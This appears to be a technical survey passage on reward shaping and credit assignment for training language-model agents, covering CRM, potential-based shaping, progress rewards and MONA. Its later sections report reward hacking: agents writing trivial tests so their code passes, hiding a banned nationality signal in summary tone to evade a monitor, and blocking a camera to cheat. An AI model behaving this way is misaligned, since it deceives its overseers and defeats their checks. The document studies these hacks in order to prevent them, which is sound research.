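Using logarithms also changes the goal when outcomes are random. Suppose one plan always gives a product of 0.5, while another gives 0.9 or 0.2 with equal probability. The second plan has the higher expected product (0.55 against 0.5), but the first has the higher expected logarithm (−0.69 against −0.86). A learner that maximises the expected logarithm therefore avoids risks that a learner maximising the expected product would take.

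### Conditional Reward Modeling

The product of ordinary PRM scores is a probability only under assumptions that the PRM's training may not enforce. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build these assumptions into the training of the reward model. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ enters a "wrong state" if no earlier step has done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The probability of avoiding one through step $t$ is

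$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k)$$

At the last step, $S_T$ is the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. Each step's reward is $\log(1 - h_t)$, which the paper derives from potential-based shaping, and these rewards add up to $\log S_T$. If the three steps of a solution have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05, the predicted chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43, and the second step receives most of the penalty.

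CRM learns from solutions labelled with their result and, for failures, the first wrong step. Training raises $S_T$ for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones. It also raises the probability the model assigns to the labelled first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses a similar formula for the position of the first error, multiplying the probability of an error there by the probabilities that all earlier steps were correct.

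CRM depends heavily on the position labels. When it chose among 32 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, its accuracy was 56.6% with all the labels, 50.6% with a tenth of them and 41.6% with none. Training only on whether each solution succeeded was not enough to produce good step scores.

The team then used CRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in percent.

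| Reward used in training | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2024, 30 problems | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| CRM | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Outcome only | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| Outcome + PURE | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Outcome + CRM | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, rewards rose while accuracy fell and answers became repetitive. CRM avoided this even without an outcome reward. Its lead over PURE on AIME 2024 is only five problems, and CRM solved three fewer with the outcome reward added, so that benchmark is a poor guide. Excluding AIME 2024, CRM still averages 49.6 against PURE's 45.4.

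Taking logarithms alone did not explain the improvement. Training on the logarithms of ordinary PRM scores produced extremely short answers and 71.4% accuracy on MATH. One plausible reason is that an ordinary PRM may give a sound step 0.8. Each such step reduces the total reward by 0.22, so the model gains by writing fewer steps. Under CRM, a sound step should have an $h$ near 0 and barely reduce the reward.

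Replacing CRM's reward with plain $1 - h_t$ also shortened the answers, which is surprising because every extra step then earns a positive reward. That version and the logarithmic PRM have identical scores on four of the six benchmarks, so the published table may contain an error.

All of these training runs were in mathematics. For agents, CRM's definition has one clear advantage over taking the worst step, because an edit that breaks a test does not count as a wrong state if the agent can still repair it. However, $S_t$ starts at 1 for every task and can never rise, so finding the faulty file can earn no more than a harmless but useless step, even though it makes success more likely. The labels would also be hard to collect, since someone would have to identify the first step after which success became impossible.

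### What this means for language-model agents

A language model's state normally includes all the text so far. A PRM that reads the same text could recompute every earlier score, so in principle the state already determines the running minimum or product. In practice, giving the critic that number is easier than having it infer the number from thousands of words. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) includes past rewards in the history that defines the agent's state.

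Long episodes can break this assumption because some agents compact their context, replacing older text with a shorter summary. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for training critics, starts additional attempts where this happens. If the summary leaves out the worst step, the state no longer determines the minimum, and the developer has to store the minimum separately.

Methods that score whole episodes avoid the Bellman equation entirely. For any function $f$ of the step scores, the policy gradient is

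$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(s_1, \dots, s_T) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\right]$$

Nothing in this formula splits $f$ into steps. GRPO can therefore compare episodes by their minimum or product as easily as by their sum.

A developer who wants a critic can give the whole aggregate as a reward at the last step, as Pan, Lialin and colleagues did in their 2023 comparison of rules. The total reward is still a sum, with only one nonzero term. The construction of Nägele and colleagues gives the same total earlier, so the critic gets feedback closer to the step that changed the aggregate.

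How much this helps depends on how well the critic learns. Liu, Kai and colleagues tested PPO critics on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From the same point in an episode, they sampled several actions, finished the episode several times after each, and compared the average results with the critic's ranking of the actions. For decisions far from the end, the critic ranked actions little better than chance. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 54.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, while GRPO, which has no critic, solved 72.8%.

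## Which step rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A step reward is certain to leave the best behaviour unchanged if it equals the change in a score assigned to each state, and that score is zero at the end of every episode. The step rewards then add up to the same total whatever the agent does. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this result, which is the basis of potential-based shaping. The guarantee doesn't cover how fast an agent learns, and common operations such as clipping and normalisation break it.

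### The theorem and its proof

A potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close a coding agent is to a fix. With $x_t$ for the state before step $t$ and $x_{T+1}$ for the state after the last step, the extra reward for step $t$ is

$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$$

Here γ is the discount, usually 1 for language models. Adding up the discounted rewards of an episode gives

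$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(x_{T+1}) - \Phi(x_1)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(x_1)$ remains. The agent has no influence on its starting state, so the expected return $J$ of every policy π (a rule for choosing actions) shifts by the same amount:

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(x_1)]$$

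The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same, not just the choice of the best one. *HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies this finite-episode version to language-model agents.

The result holds however wrong the potential is. It also holds at any process weight λ, because λΦ is itself a potential. With a plain sum of step scores, λ must be below $1/T_{\max}$ just to ensure that every success scores higher than every failure.

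Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Unless the developer knows more about the task, any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies of one given task. A different bonus may therefore be harmless in a particular case, but the developer has to check that it preserves the best policies there.

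*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) gives the condition on the final potential as the only requirement on Φ in finite episodes. Without it, the total reward depends on where the episode ends, and an agent can gain by stopping in a state that only looks good. Conditional Reward Modeling keeps its final term, $\log S_T$, so the guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged doesn't cover it.

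### Why loops and padding earn nothing

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a bicycle that moves along a row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose a developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. If the developer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a move back also loses 3. The round trip then earns −2, the same as before shaping.

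The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

A language-model agent never returns to the same state, because its conversation keeps growing. But the step rewards still cancel out whenever the potential returns to an earlier value.

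The table uses the step scores of the four example episodes as potentials, with γ = 1, a process weight of 1 and an assumed starting potential of 0.5. The last score of each episode is not used because the final potential must be zero.

| Episode | Result | Payment for each step | Total | Total with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 0.4, −0.3, −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Success | 0.3, −0.6, 0.6, −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
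| C | Failure | 0.3, then 0 six times, then −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | Failure | 0.2, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In episode C, the six middle steps earn zero reward, as would ten more steps at 0.8. In episode B, the third step earns back what the second step lost, so the agent gets credit for recovering from a mistake, which it doesn't under the minimum.

However, the scheme doesn't find errors the PRM missed. C's whole loss falls on its last step, even if the real mistake came earlier.

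### Bonuses that can change the best policy

Suppose a coding agent can choose between two plans. The direct plan takes 3 steps and succeeds 70% of the time. The long plan takes 10 steps, reproduces the bug along the way and succeeds 60% of the time. Every state scores 0.8 until the end, and the starting potential is 0.5.

| Extra reward | Direct plan | Long plan | Higher expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
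| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | Direct |
| 0.05 × the state's score, at every step | 0.82 | 1.00 | Long |
| 0.2, once, for reproducing the bug | 0.70 | 0.80 | Long |
| 0.02 for every step | 0.76 | 0.80 | Long |
| Change in potential | 0.20 | 0.10 | Direct |

An agent that gets a bonus for being in a good state keeps receiving the bonus for as long as it stays there. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem with a robot soccer player that receives extra reward for getting the ball. The reward for touching the ball can add up until it outweighs the reward for the actual goal.

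Rewarding a milestone only once stops this accumulation. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for search agents, rewards each required piece of evidence only at the turn where it first appears. But a one-time reward can still favour a plan that reaches the milestone more often and solves the task less often, as in the table. A developer can restore the guarantee by making the milestone part of the potential, so that the agent gains 0.2 when it reproduces the bug and loses 0.2 at its final step.

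A bonus at every step favours longer episodes, and a bonus for a particular action favours that action whether or not it helps. Yi and Song prove the second point with a one-step task in which submitting succeeds and earns 1, while checking fails and earns 0. If checking carries a bonus greater than 1, it becomes the best action. Yi and Song therefore reward only the final result when they train a controller to decide when an agent should check, revise or submit its work.

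*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied bonuses that aren't guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, using a set of small grid worlds called MiniGrid. Language models wrote the reward functions, which were then used to train separate agents that were not language models, with PPO. One common failure was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates bonuses without completing the task. In a room with a lava barrier, the average success rate was 64.4% without shaping and 38.2% with a reward function written in one attempt, although results varied widely between seeds.

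Such bonuses can also greatly improve success rates. In a harder task with a key and a locked door, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 97.6% of the time after a language model revised the reward function using results from short training runs. A bonus that could change the best policy may still be worth using if the agent would otherwise almost never reach the goal.

### Paying for progress

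A natural choice of potential is the chance of success from a state. A step then earns the change in that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use this idea to train models on mathematics, but they measure the chance for a second model, the "prover", rather than for the model in training. For a step $a_t$ from state $x_t$, the progress under prover μ is

$$A^{\mu}(x_t, a_t) = Q^{\mu}(x_t, a_t) - V^{\mu}(x_t)$$

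where $V^{\mu}$ is the prover's chance of finishing correctly before the step and $Q^{\mu}$ its chance after it. To estimate these chances, the team sampled continuations from the prover. They then trained a verifier to predict progress and used its predictions in a combined reward for each step:

$$Q^{\pi}(x_t, a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(x_t, a_t)$$

The first term is the chance of success for the model in training, π, and α is the weight on progress.

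The prover has to be a different model from π because the outcome reward already pushes π towards steps that raise its own chance of success. Rewarding progress under π as well, by adding $\alpha A^{\pi}$, only makes the expected update $1 + \alpha$ times as large.

The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover fails after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so both see almost no progress anywhere. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with best-of-$K$ provers, which sample $K$ solutions and keep a correct one if there is one. Their chance of success is

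$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1 - Q^{\pi})^K$$

Suppose the model would succeed 5% of the time after one step and 20% of the time after another.

| Prover | After the first step | After the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself ($K = 1$) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the two steps most clearly. In the team's search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, it also led to better results than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

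Setlur and colleagues prove a more general version for an idealised learner that knows the exact value of every step. For a small learning rate η, the improvement from one update is at least proportional to

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_{a \sim \pi}(A^{\mu}) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}(A^{\mu} A^{\pi})\right]$$

The first term is large when the prover distinguishes clearly between the steps the model might take. The second is negative when steps that raise the prover's chance of success lower the model's. A weaker model can therefore be a useful prover for a stronger one, provided their chances of success don't diverge too much.

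Experiments with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters support this. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both. Adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over training on an outcome reward model alone, and training needed about a sixth of the samples to reach the same accuracy. With progress rewards, the smaller model also did better when it had up to 128 attempts at each problem. From 64 attempts onward, the version trained only on outcomes did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

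These are large gains for a process reward, but the comparison is with a learned outcome model, and all the results are in mathematics. The prover stayed fixed during training, so the experiments don't show whether updating it would help.

The team also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success, $Q^{\mu}$, instead of the change in it. This is a bonus for being in a good state. The model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step that earns a positive reward because the prover can still succeed afterwards. In one example, it then set up the right formula for choosing 4 people from 25 but gave the answer as 104,005 instead of 12,650.

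For the idealised learner, $Q^{\mu}$ and $A^{\mu}$ lead to the same update, because they differ only by a constant for all steps from a given state. The failure came from training on limited samples, in which the useless opening kept earning a reward.

### Clipped changes or the whole gain

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, tested two ways of adding up changes in a potential for search agents. Their agents could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering a question. The potential is the average log-probability per token that a frozen copy of the current model gives to the correct answer:

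$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_\ell \mid \text{question}, D, y_{<\ell})$$

Here $D$ is the set of documents found so far and $y$ is the correct answer, which has $L$ tokens. The copy receives only the question and the documents, so the agent can't raise the potential by hinting at an answer in its reasoning.

If $\Delta_j$ is the change in potential from search $j$ and $D_k$ the set of documents after search $k$, the two variants give search $k$ these returns:

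$$U_k^{\text{Step}} = \frac{1}{cH} \sum_{j=k}^{H} \text{clip}(\Delta_j, -c, c)$$

$$U_k^{\text{Horizon}} = \frac{\Phi(D_H) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{cH}$$

The agent can make at most $H = 3$ searches. ECA-Step limits each change to between $-c$ and $c$, with $c = 2$, before adding the changes together, so that one search can't dominate. ECA-Horizon keeps the whole gain from search $k$ to the end. Both credit a search with later gains, because the first document may supply only a name that the agent needs for its next query.

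In the paper's example, the potential starts at −8 and the three searches move it to −4, −7 and −7.

| Search | Change in potential | Return with ECA-Step | Return with ECA-Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −3 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first search was useful, but ECA-Step gives it no credit because clipping turns +4 and −3 into +2 and −2, which cancel out. Clipping can also reward a loop. If the potential falls by 4 and then rises by 2 twice, returning the agent to where it started, the clipped changes add up to +2.

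Both variants then normalise each return against four other attempts at the same question and limit the result to between −2 and 2. A search that finds no new documents can't get positive credit. The method multiplies each search's credit by 0.1 and adds it to the outcome advantage, but only for the tokens of that search and the reasoning before it.

The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks and the share of episodes with a repeated query, both in percent, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

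| Reward | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Repeated queries, 3B | Repeated queries, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 37.19 | 37.82 | 42.40 | 0.71 |
| ECA-Step | 38.05 | 41.65 | 30.26 | 8.37 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22 | 42.62 | 24.84 | 8.42 |

Both variants beat GRPO, but the large gain for the 7B model is partly due to a weak baseline. RLOO, which also uses only outcome rewards, reached 40.56% with that model, about 2 points below ECA-Horizon. The smaller model repeated fewer queries with either variant, while the larger one repeated more.

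The evidence that keeping the whole gain beats clipping is weak. ECA-Horizon leads by 0.17 and 0.97 points, and the paper gives no error bars. About a third of the larger gap comes from three questions in Bamboogle, which has only 125. On 816 questions about news articles, which the agents had not trained on, ECA-Step did better with the 3B model (84.68% against 82.48%) and slightly worse with the 7B model (88.85% against 89.22%).

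Changing where the credit was applied made a bigger difference. Applying ECA-Step only to the words of the query, not the reasoning before it, lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 35.27%, below GRPO. Applying the first search's credit to the whole episode gave 36.42%. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) likewise found that credit for retrieved evidence works best when it is given only to the search that retrieved it.

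When one attempt in a group of eight finds something useful and the rest find nothing, ordinary normalisation gives that attempt a score of about 2.47, however large the gain. ECA-Step's accuracy fell to 36.01% when it used ordinary normalisation instead of comparing each attempt with four others.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neither variant has the guarantee of potential-based shaping, because both normalise and clip the credit and restrict it to certain tokens. ECA-Horizon would lack the guarantee even without those operations, because it keeps the final potential and so rewards the agent for ending with good evidence.

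### Where the guarantee stops

In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) propose using a language model's progress scores as potentials. They note that wrong scores can slow learning but can't change the best policy. In a check on a three-state task, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times the size of the original reward.

For the step rewards to cancel, the potential at the end of one step must equal the potential at the start of the next. However, the proposed algorithm for agents with subgoals doesn't meet this condition when the subgoal changes. It scores the states before and after a step against the same subgoal, then switches to the next subgoal for the following step. The credit for finishing the old subgoal therefore never cancels, and it works like a milestone bonus.

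The size of the potential can also affect learning. At the final step, the agent loses the potential it has built up. If that loss exceeds the reward for success, the step that reaches the goal earns a negative reward, which can mislead an agent early in training. Müller and Kudenko therefore cap the potential at 0.9 when the goal is worth 1. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary bonuses, but that learning was much less sensitive to the scale of the potential-based rewards.

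Normalising the step rewards can make them favour longer episodes again. The 18 step rewards in the four example episodes average −0.11. Subtracting this average adds 0.11 to each step's reward, which changes the process totals as follows.

| Episode | Steps | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| C | 8 | −0.5 | +0.39 |
| D | 3 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

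The long failure now has the highest process total, although its extra steps earned nothing before normalisation.

When a method uses only each episode's total reward, an exact potential term has no effect. Attempts at the same task start from the same state, so every total changes by the same $-\Phi(x_1)$, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's mean. The potential therefore can't help when every attempt in a group fails.

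Giving each step its reward-to-go doesn't add new credit either. With γ = 1, the new reward-to-go is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(x_t)$$

The potential now acts as a baseline, so the expected update stays the same. For simple learners that store a separate value for every state and action, adding a potential has the same effect as initializing those values to the potential.

Setlur and colleagues get a different expected update because they credit each step with its own progress but not that of later steps. The step rewards then don't cancel, so the best behaviour is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For example, if a step raises the prover's chance of success by 0.3 but lowers the trained model's own chance by 0.1, training makes that step more likely whenever α is above one third.

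## Should a step be credited with what later steps earn?

Crediting a step with what later steps earn helps an agent learn useful preparation, such as a search that leads to the right document two turns later. It also rewards preparation for cheating, such as writing a test that any code will pass. In experiments with search agents, crediting a step with rewards from only the next few steps worked better than including rewards from much later ones. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, gives each step only its own reward and relies on an overseer to judge how useful the step will be later.

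### Three ways to spread the same scores

Episode B has step scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A developer can credit each step with its own score, with all the scores from that step onward (the reward-to-go), or with all the scores up to and including that step.

| Credit | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reward-to-go | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
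| Accumulated from the start | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Reward-to-go gives the bad second step more credit than the good third one, only because more steps follow it. Accumulation gives more credit to late steps instead, so the fourth step gets more than three times as much as the first for the same score.

The next table shows each step's credit minus the average credit at the same step number across the four example episodes. This baseline for position corrects the order of the second and third steps.

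| Credit minus the average for that position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | −0.28 | +0.13 | 0 |
| Reward-to-go | −0.55 | −0.55 | −0.28 | −1.60 |
| Accumulated from the start | 0 | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.30 |

Episode length still distorts the reward-to-go. Only B and C reach a fourth step, and C has four more steps after it, so B's good final step gets the lowest credit of any step. A learned critic avoids this by predicting a baseline for each state instead of each position. AgentPRM, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, trains such a critic.

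Under accumulation, B's last two steps are penalized for the second step. On average, the update is the same as with immediate credit because the earlier scores act as a baseline, but they usually make it noisier.

### Reward-to-go in DeepSeekMath

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes a version with process rewards. It normalises every step score against all the steps in the group, then adds up the normalised scores from the current step onward:

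$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \frac{s_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The 18 step scores in the four example episodes have a mean μ of 0.70 and a standard deviation σ of about 0.22. Episode B's advantages are therefore −0.91, −1.37, +0.91 and +0.46, so the second step has the lowest advantage. Subtracting the mean from every score takes away 0.70 for each step still to come, so it works as a baseline that adjusts for the number of steps left.

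It doesn't remove the reward for length, because step scores above the mean still add up. The first step of the failed episode C gets +3.66, compared with +1.37 for the first step of the successful episode A.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that, for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, process supervision beat outcome supervision on two mathematics benchmarks. Both versions used learned reward models, so the result doesn't show how process supervision compares with checking the final answer directly. The paper also doesn't compare reward-to-go with immediate credit.

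### What the discount factor does

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 covers the range between immediate credit and the full reward-to-go:

$$G_t = s_t + \gamma s_{t+1} + \gamma^2 s_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0, a step gets only its own score, and with γ = 1, it also gets every later score in full. In episode B, the second step outranks the third only if γ is above about 0.87. At γ = 0.95, a score ten steps later counts for 60% of its value, and one fifty steps later counts for 8%.

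*Kevin* (2025) tested discounts on a model that writes CUDA kernels (small programs for graphics processors) and revises them over several turns. Each version gets a score. When a turn earned only its own score, a weak early version got no credit for leading to a fast one later. The paper therefore tried two ways of crediting a turn with later scores, using either the discounted sum or the largest discounted score.

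Summing scores with γ = 0.4 led to the most improvement over eight turns, although first attempts were weaker. At that discount, a step is credited with only 16% of the score of a kernel written two turns later. The maximum did better with γ = 0.8 and fewer turns, so the best discount may depend on the aggregation function.

### Accumulating from the start: SPRO

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, accumulate scores from the start. Their method, SPRO, treats each token as a step and needs no separate PRM. The credit for token $t$ is

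$$C_t = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and β sets the scale. A token scores above zero if training has made it more likely. All scores therefore start at zero, and afterwards they reinforce changes that training has already made, whether or not those changes were good.

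At each token position, SPRO subtracts the average $C_t$ of all answers that reach that position from each answer's own $C_t$. If only one answer reaches a position, its process advantage there is zero, so it can't gain by being longer than the rest. SPRO then adds the process advantage to the outcome advantage.

The team argues that a score should cover the whole text so far because the model's internal state does too. They also show that $C_t$ equals the rewards so far plus the value of what follows, up to a constant. But this holds for a reward function under which the current model is already optimal, and that function may be very different from the one the developer cares about.

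The ablation shows accuracy in percent at different training steps. The basic version scores tokens separately and normalises all of them as one group.

| Version | Step 120 | Step 160 | Step 400 | Step 412 | Step 596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.6 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| With accumulation | 33.8 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 11.1 | – |
| With accumulation and position baseline (SPRO) | 33.8 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

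Accumulation delayed the collapse, and adding the position baseline prevented it for the rest of the run. At step 400, accumulation was almost equally accurate with and without the baseline, so the baseline mainly improved stability. The team didn't test the baseline without accumulation, so it's unclear whether accumulation is necessary.

After 432 training steps, SPRO averaged 36.6% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 32.3% for outcome-only GRPO. Its answers were also shorter on all five benchmarks with reported lengths. The benchmarks tested written solutions and programs, so the experiments don't cover tool-using agents.

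### How far ahead should an agent's credit reach?

Agents often have to make one tool call before the next can be useful. For example, a search may return only links, and the agent finds the evidence when it opens one. *TRACE* scores each call by how much it raises a frozen model's confidence in the correct answer, so the search may score zero.

The method therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own score and the next few:

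$$c_t = \frac{\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}\delta_{t+K-1}}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}}$$

Here δ is the score of a call and $K$ is the number of calls included. The main experiments used $K = 3$ and γ = 0.8. If a search scores 0, the next call opens a page and scores 1, and the two calls after that score 0, the search is credited with 0.33 and the page opening with 0.41.

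The team varied $K$ with a 4-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions over a fixed collection of documents. The agent scored 30.0 without credit for later steps, 34.7 and 35.6 with two moderate values of $K$, and 28.9 with the largest. Looking too far ahead probably credits calls for progress they had little to do with. Each result comes from a single training run, so the drop at the largest $K$ is clearer than which value is best.

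*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links a search only to the later steps that used it. Its agents search the web and write reports, which a language model grades against a list of requirements. For each requirement that a page supports with new evidence, opening the page earns 0.2 if the support is partial and 0.5 if the evidence is high-value. A search earns the credit of any page it listed that the agent later opened, up to a limit of 1. It also earns 0.1 for each requirement supported by the preview text of a result the agent didn't open.

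The table shows average scores on four research benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. All the versions with process credit also use the outcome reward.

| Process credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 58.2 |
| Opened pages | 59.7 |
| Opened pages and the searches that found them | 60.4 |
| The same, plus evidence in search previews | 61.7 |
| The same, plus later credit discounted by 0.95 | 59.9 |

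Spreading credit to all earlier turns lowered the score on every benchmark. With a discount of 0.95, the first turn gets 63% of the credit for a page opened on the tenth turn, even if the two are unrelated. Crediting the search that found the page doesn't require guessing which earlier turns helped, but it works only when the tools leave a clear link between steps.

*ProCredit* (2026) credits each of an agent's turns with the progress rewards earned from that turn onward. Giving every token in a turn the same credit, rather than reducing it from token to token, raised task completion by 8.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points for a 9-billion-parameter one. GiGPO, which groups turns that start from matching states, did worse than ProCredit at all three model sizes, although it used the same rewards and its advantages differed only by a baseline term. The choice of baseline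 can therefore matter even when the rewards and the horizon stay the same.

### How MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that need at least two coordinated steps. An early step can look harmless and earn nothing by itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning still makes it more likely because it gets credit for the reward that follows.

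MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, it trains the agent to maximise only

$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges in advance how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps don't count, as with a discount of 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees why each step is useful.

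Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes. The overseer checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
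|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives both choices the same credit, so it removes the incentive to cheat even though the overseer never notices that the tests are trivial. Discounting later rewards would only weaken the incentive, since at γ = 0.4 trivial tests would still earn 0.50 and thorough ones 0.34.

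Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path leads from its action through that variable to a reward credited to the action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward, but under MONA they run only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. Because the approval still counts, the agent still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is.

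The proof concerns incentives, so it doesn't rule out multi-step hacks. The first part of a hack might earn a high immediate reward by coincidence, or the agent might have learned the behaviour before this training.

### The three test environments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Two of them used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in two-step episodes. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how many earlier steps each reward was credited to.

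**Writing tests, then code.** This environment works like the example above. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Its training reward was high, but its programs did badly on held-out tests, where the MONA agent did better despite earning less reward in training. The pattern appeared across ten random seeds. However, the starting point was unusual because the team had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve.

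In a loan application task, the agent had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

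The agent given ordinary training exceeded that limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, then based its decisions on that tone. When the team swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

The monitor had little effect. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. Limiting the credit therefore seems to have prevented the hack in this environment, with the approval contributing little.

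In *Camera Dropbox*, a simple agent on a 4-by-4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. It is supposed to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With ordinary PPO training, it did this in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera to cheat and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from the original team's published data.

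The original team also started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. MONA therefore does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

### How much depends on the overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises perfectly under MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. They also prove that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals that state's value under the expert's policy. In practice, nobody knows these values for difficult tasks, so the approval has to come from a person, a model or a set of rules.

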